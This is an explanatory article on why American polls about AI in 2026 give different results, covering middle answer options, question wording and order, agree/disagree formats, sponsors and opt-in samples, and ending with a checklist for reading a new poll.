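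Changing a belief also changes support for a policy only as far as that support depends on the belief. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, support for regulation moved about a fifth as much as beliefs about the environment, in both directions (4.2/20.5 and 5.4/29.4). People have many other reasons to want AI companies regulated, such as fear for their jobs or distrust of the companies' leaders, and a text about electricity doesn't change those reasons.

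Replacing "allow" with "forbid" in a poll question changes what people commit to by answering, whereas renaming AI does not. Someone who says yes to forbidding a speech accepts a ban, while someone who says no to allowing it may only be withholding approval. Replacing "AI" with "advanced algorithms" should therefore change answers less than replacing "limit" with "ban", although no experiment here has compared the two.

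A four-point wording effect would make no practical difference to Quinnipiac's finding that 86% support independent safety standards, but it could easily reverse the result of Fox News's question on international cooperation, where the two sides were only two points apart.

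## Why do polls on the same subject give different numbers?

Polls on AI give different numbers mostly because they offer different answer choices and ask about different things, such as people's own lives or society as a whole. Dates, samples and sponsors also matter. In the best recent American surveys, these differences greatly affect how negative the public looks, but they rarely make positive answers outnumber negative ones.

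Roser (2026) compared five such surveys, all of which used probability samples, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* for Our World in Data. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In an Ipsos survey, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The other two surveys were Annenberg's and the one in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

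| Survey in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle option | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% | 43 points | 5.8 to 1 |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good | 39% | 9% | 52% | 30 points | 4.3 to 1 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July | Impact on the country over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% | 21 points | 2.2 to 1 |
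| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | none | 21 points | 1.6 to 1 |
| ABC News (Ipsos), October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | none | 15 points | 1.4 to 1 |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every survey, but a journalist could use Pew's ratio to describe a hostile public or the Ipsos percentages to describe a divided one. Ratios are less reliable than percentages because they leave out everyone in the middle and depend heavily on the smaller number. Pew's 9% has a margin of error of about one point, so chance alone could put its ratio anywhere between about 5.2 and 6.5. Annenberg and Quinnipiac found the same gap between negative and positive answers but quite different ratios.

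### The middle option

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question, but only Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In Gallup's poll, 52% chose that answer, 39% said AI does more harm and 9% said more good. In Quinnipiac's, 55% said more harm, 34% said more good and 11% gave no opinion. If nothing else had differed between the polls, removing the middle option would have moved 16 points to harm, 25 to good and 11 to no opinion.

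On that assumption, the middle option attracts about three-quarters of the people who would otherwise expect more good than harm (25/34), but less than a third of those who would expect more harm than good (16/55). The people who still pick a side then lean more heavily toward harm, even though fewer people give a negative answer. Optimists may hold their view less firmly. But the middle option may not explain the whole difference, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, while Gallup describes its results as being about society in general.

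Questions within the same poll can also give different numbers. Smith's *Poll* (2026) describes an NBC News survey in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. On a question about feelings, 46% were negative and 26% positive. The second result looks milder because 28% took neither side, compared with 9% on risks and benefits. Among voters who took a side, 63% were negative on the first question and 64% on the second.

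Sometimes most people want the middle option. When Quinnipiac asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human, 81% wanted both a human and AI, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. Without the combined option, most respondents would have had to choose an answer they didn't prefer, and the result might have looked like strong opposition to medical AI.

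Pew's middle option is harder to interpret. Someone torn between hope and fear can choose "equally concerned and excited", but so can someone who hardly cares about AI, since the question has no "neither" option. In the Pew Research Center (2025) questionnaire, the two one-sided answers swap places at random and the middle one always comes last. Neither side gains an advantage from being listed first, but this design doesn't show how the middle option's position affects how many people choose it.

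### Feelings, expected harm and society

Pew probably finds so few people positive about AI partly because it asks whether they are excited, which is a high standard. A nurse may find AI useful for writing up her notes without being excited about it. When Public First, a research firm, let Americans choose from a list of emotions about AI, they most often chose curiosity, an option Pew's question doesn't offer.

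People can be both concerned and excited about AI. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately in March, and 80% were at least somewhat concerned while 35% were at least somewhat excited. At least 15% were therefore both (80 + 35 − 100). Pew asks people to compare the two feelings, so someone who is quite excited but slightly more concerned counts only as concerned.

Questions about society usually get more negative answers than questions about people's own lives. In the Ipsos poll, which asked the same people both, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that half of voters in a Fox News poll thought AI was good in day-to-day life, but only 37% thought it was good for society.

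Even two questions about personal life can produce different results. In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, almost the same as in March. Ipsos found its nearly even split only about two weeks later. Neither poll reports a middle option for these questions. Quinnipiac asked what AI will do, while ABC News describes the Ipsos answers in the present tense. People may be satisfied with the AI they use now and still worry about what comes next. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone and Ipsos used an online panel, so tense is only one possible explanation.

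These results show that "no matter how you ask" in Roser's title is too strong. More Americans are negative than positive on all five questions in the comparison, but not on the personal question in one of the same surveys.

### The same question in a different year

Pew's question about concern and excitement has the longest trend of the five. Between November 2021 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 52%, and the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

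Pew reworded its question after 2021 and also removed an opening sentence about the tasks AI programs learn, but these changes probably explain little of the rise in concern. In December 2022, with the new wording, 38% were more concerned, one point more than in 2021. The share rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, with the same wording. The safest comparison still starts in 2022, after the wording changed.

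ChatGPT had been available for about two weeks when Pew ran the December 2022 survey. By the following summer, the share choosing the middle option had fallen by 10 points and the share choosing the excited answer had fallen by 5, so most of the net rise in concern came from the middle.

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show that overall concern has held steady since 2023, while rising from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and falling from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Two polls taken years apart can therefore give the same overall number even if the mix of people who are concerned has changed.

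Quinnipiac and Gallup found more change over the past year than Pew did. The share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, and from 31% to 39% in Gallup's. In Pew's polls, the share more concerned than excited rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026. Pew's question may miss some of the change because people who were already more concerned than excited can't give a more negative answer.

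Individual answers also change more than the totals do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position. Yet the negative share in the full samples changed only from 42% to 39%, because many individual changes cancelled out. The correlation for how often people said they had used AI was 0.66. Opinions about AI's impact were therefore about as stable as reports of behaviour, which is a reason to think many of these opinions are real.

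### Agreeing with a statement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially if they have no strong view. An agree/disagree question can therefore make a position look more popular than a question that presents both sides would.

Results on benefits and risks are consistent with this. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* cites a 2025 Ipsos poll that asked whether AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks"; 42% of Americans agreed and 41% disagreed. When the NBC survey asked voters to choose between risks and benefits, only 34% thought the benefits were greater. However, the surveys were in different years, and AI products may sound less harmful than AI in general.

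Polls on AI in warfare may also differ because they ask about different decisions. In Morning Consult's poll, 79% agreed that a human should always have the final say over lethal force. A month later, Quinnipiac asked whether people supported or opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 51% opposed it while 36% supported it. The agree/disagree format may account for some of the difference, but a person can, without contradiction, want AI to select targets and a human to decide whether to fire.

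In a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. Agreeing with both is not necessarily careless, because the two statements are compatible and probably both true.

Some people may agree with a statement whichever way it is worded. Pollsters can measure this tendency by reversing the statement for a random half of the sample. Suppose 41% of one half disagree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while 51% of the other half agree that it has more drawbacks than benefits. The 10-point difference would suggest that some people would agree with either version.

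Another solution is to offer two opposing statements. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* describes a choice between AI's "tremendous potential" to improve the respondent's life and its "significant risks" to their quality of life. With this format, respondents' habit of agreeing with statements doesn't favor either side. But the second statement mentions job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data, so nobody can tell which of these persuaded people to choose it.

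The agree/disagree format doesn't determine the result by itself. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that in April 2023, 43% agreed that the government should act to prevent job losses from AI and 42% disagreed, but by January 2026, 72% agreed and 18% disagreed. A constant tendency to agree can't explain that 29-point rise.

### Naming a cost

Support for controlling AI is more informative when the question includes a downside. The Searchlight Institute asked about one and found that 67% supported regulated AI research even if other countries went faster.

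The options offered matter as much as the cost. When Searchlight asked people to choose only between unregulated development and a ban on research, unregulated development was narrowly ahead. When regulated research was also an option, at most 33% preferred something else. Headlines based on these two questions could give quite different impressions of public opinion.

Even when a question mentions a downside, respondents have to imagine many of the details. They might accept regulated research if Canada moved ahead by a few months, but not if China moved ahead by ten years.

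Ratings and forced choices can also produce different priorities. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that adults in the AP-NORC poll were about equally likely to call protecting workers and keeping AI under human control highly important. The Foundation for American Innovation asked voters which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption. Both results can be right, because people can care a great deal about two things and still put one first when they have to choose.

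### What people think "AI" means

Quinnipiac told respondents in March that AI enables computers to do tasks such as "creating text, images, and making decisions". Most of the other general questions in Roser's comparison don't mention a specific use of AI.

Opinions of AI vary widely by use. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one. A respondent who thinks of cancer drugs when answering a general question about AI may therefore answer differently from one who thinks of stolen data.

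Naming a familiar example doesn't necessarily make people more positive, though. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked in December 2025 whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% said good while 40% said bad. A month earlier, 37% of voters in the Fox News poll said AI was good for society. That four-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. The share answering "bad" in Napolitan's polling had risen much more, from 28% in July.

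People answering the same question about AI can have different technologies in mind. Second Raven, a research firm that uses AI to interview people, put the Ipsos statement about benefits and drawbacks to 500 American adults on October 30, 2025, and published the results in May 2026. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while others thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

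The larger difference was between people who considered only their own experience and those who also considered society.

| What respondents considered | Share of sample | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

The 31-point difference in agreement between the two groups, of about 320 and 180 people, is far too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that the answers depended "entirely" on what people were thinking about, as Second Raven concluded, because the firm didn't randomly assign anyone to think about society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention lost jobs or surveillance. And since the interview came after the question, some people may have been justifying the answer they had already given.

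The Ipsos poll for ABC News suggests a smaller effect. When the same people judged how AI would affect them and how it would affect society, the share giving a positive answer differed by 8 points. The questions differed from Second Raven's, but this comparison doesn't depend on which people chose to think about society.

Second Raven also gives little detail about how it recruited respondents or sorted their explanations, and it has an interest in showing that AI interviews reveal what ordinary polls miss. People who distrust AI may have been less willing to talk to an AI interviewer. The firm says its overall result "looked familiar", but only 20% of its respondents disagreed with the statement, about half the share in the Ipsos poll it was repeating. For these reasons, the exercise is useful mainly as a source of ideas for better questions.

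### Question order

Earlier questions can influence later answers by bringing certain ideas to mind. In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked people how excited and how concerned they were about AI, and how much they trusted the information it gives, before asking whether it would do more harm than good. A respondent who had just said that AI was hardly ever trustworthy might have been more likely to expect harm.

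Dreksler and colleagues list question order among the reasons to interpret surveys cautiously. Quinnipiac asked everyone the questions in the same order, so its results can't show whether the order affected the answers. To find out, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample about harm and good first.

### Sponsors and samples

A sponsor can influence the impression a poll gives by choosing its subject, even without loaded wording. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked about superhuman AI, and most people opposed developing it under current conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation asked whether AI would be more helpful or harmful in the future, and voters were divided, with 42% saying helpful and 39% harmful. Both results may be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading idea of how Americans view AI.

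A poll's sponsor is a reason to check the full questionnaire, not to dismiss the result. For example, the Rasmussen and Heartland poll on government by AI asked questions that opened with complaints about human institutions, as the topline shows.

Roser excluded opt-in panels because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% asking the same question on its probability panel. If 3% was the true figure and every bogus respondent agreed, about 17.5% of the opt-in answers would have been bogus (0.175 + 0.825 × 0.03 ≈ 0.20).

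The same number of bogus answers would matter less on a question with a clear majority. If 64% of real respondents thought AI was developing too fast and all the bogus ones said so too, the result would be about 70%, a noticeable error that wouldn't change the conclusion. In practice, YouGov's opt-in panel came within two points of AP-NORC's and Pew Research Center's probability samples on this subject.

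Opt-in panels also make experiments with thousands of people affordable. If the pollster assigns question versions at random, comparing the answers to each version can be informative even when the overall percentages don't represent the country.

Polls of an outlet's own readers are much weaker evidence of public opinion. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that 88% of its readers agreed that AI was advancing faster than our ability to control it. These readers may differ from the general public in many ways, and the agree/disagree format may also have raised the figure.

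### A checklist for reading a new poll

Fortune's headline about the AP-NORC poll included the claim that "8 in 10 want it kept under human control". A few questions help to establish what that means:

1. **What did people actually answer?** They rated how important it was for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The eight in ten are those who said "extremely" or "very" important.
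2. **What else could they choose?** They could call every goal highly important, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.
3. **Did the question mention a cost?** No, unlike Searchlight's question on regulated research.
4. **What do "AI" and "control" mean?** The question left both to the respondents.
5. **Who answered, and when?** A probability sample of adults answered in late September 2026, when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.
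6. **Who ran the poll?** A news agency and a research organisation ran it, and neither campaigns for or against AI.
7. **Do other polls agree?** The Blue Rose survey found that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. That supports the general direction, but it is a stricter demand than keeping AI under control.

A more accurate headline would be "8 in 10 say keeping AI under human control is an important job for government".
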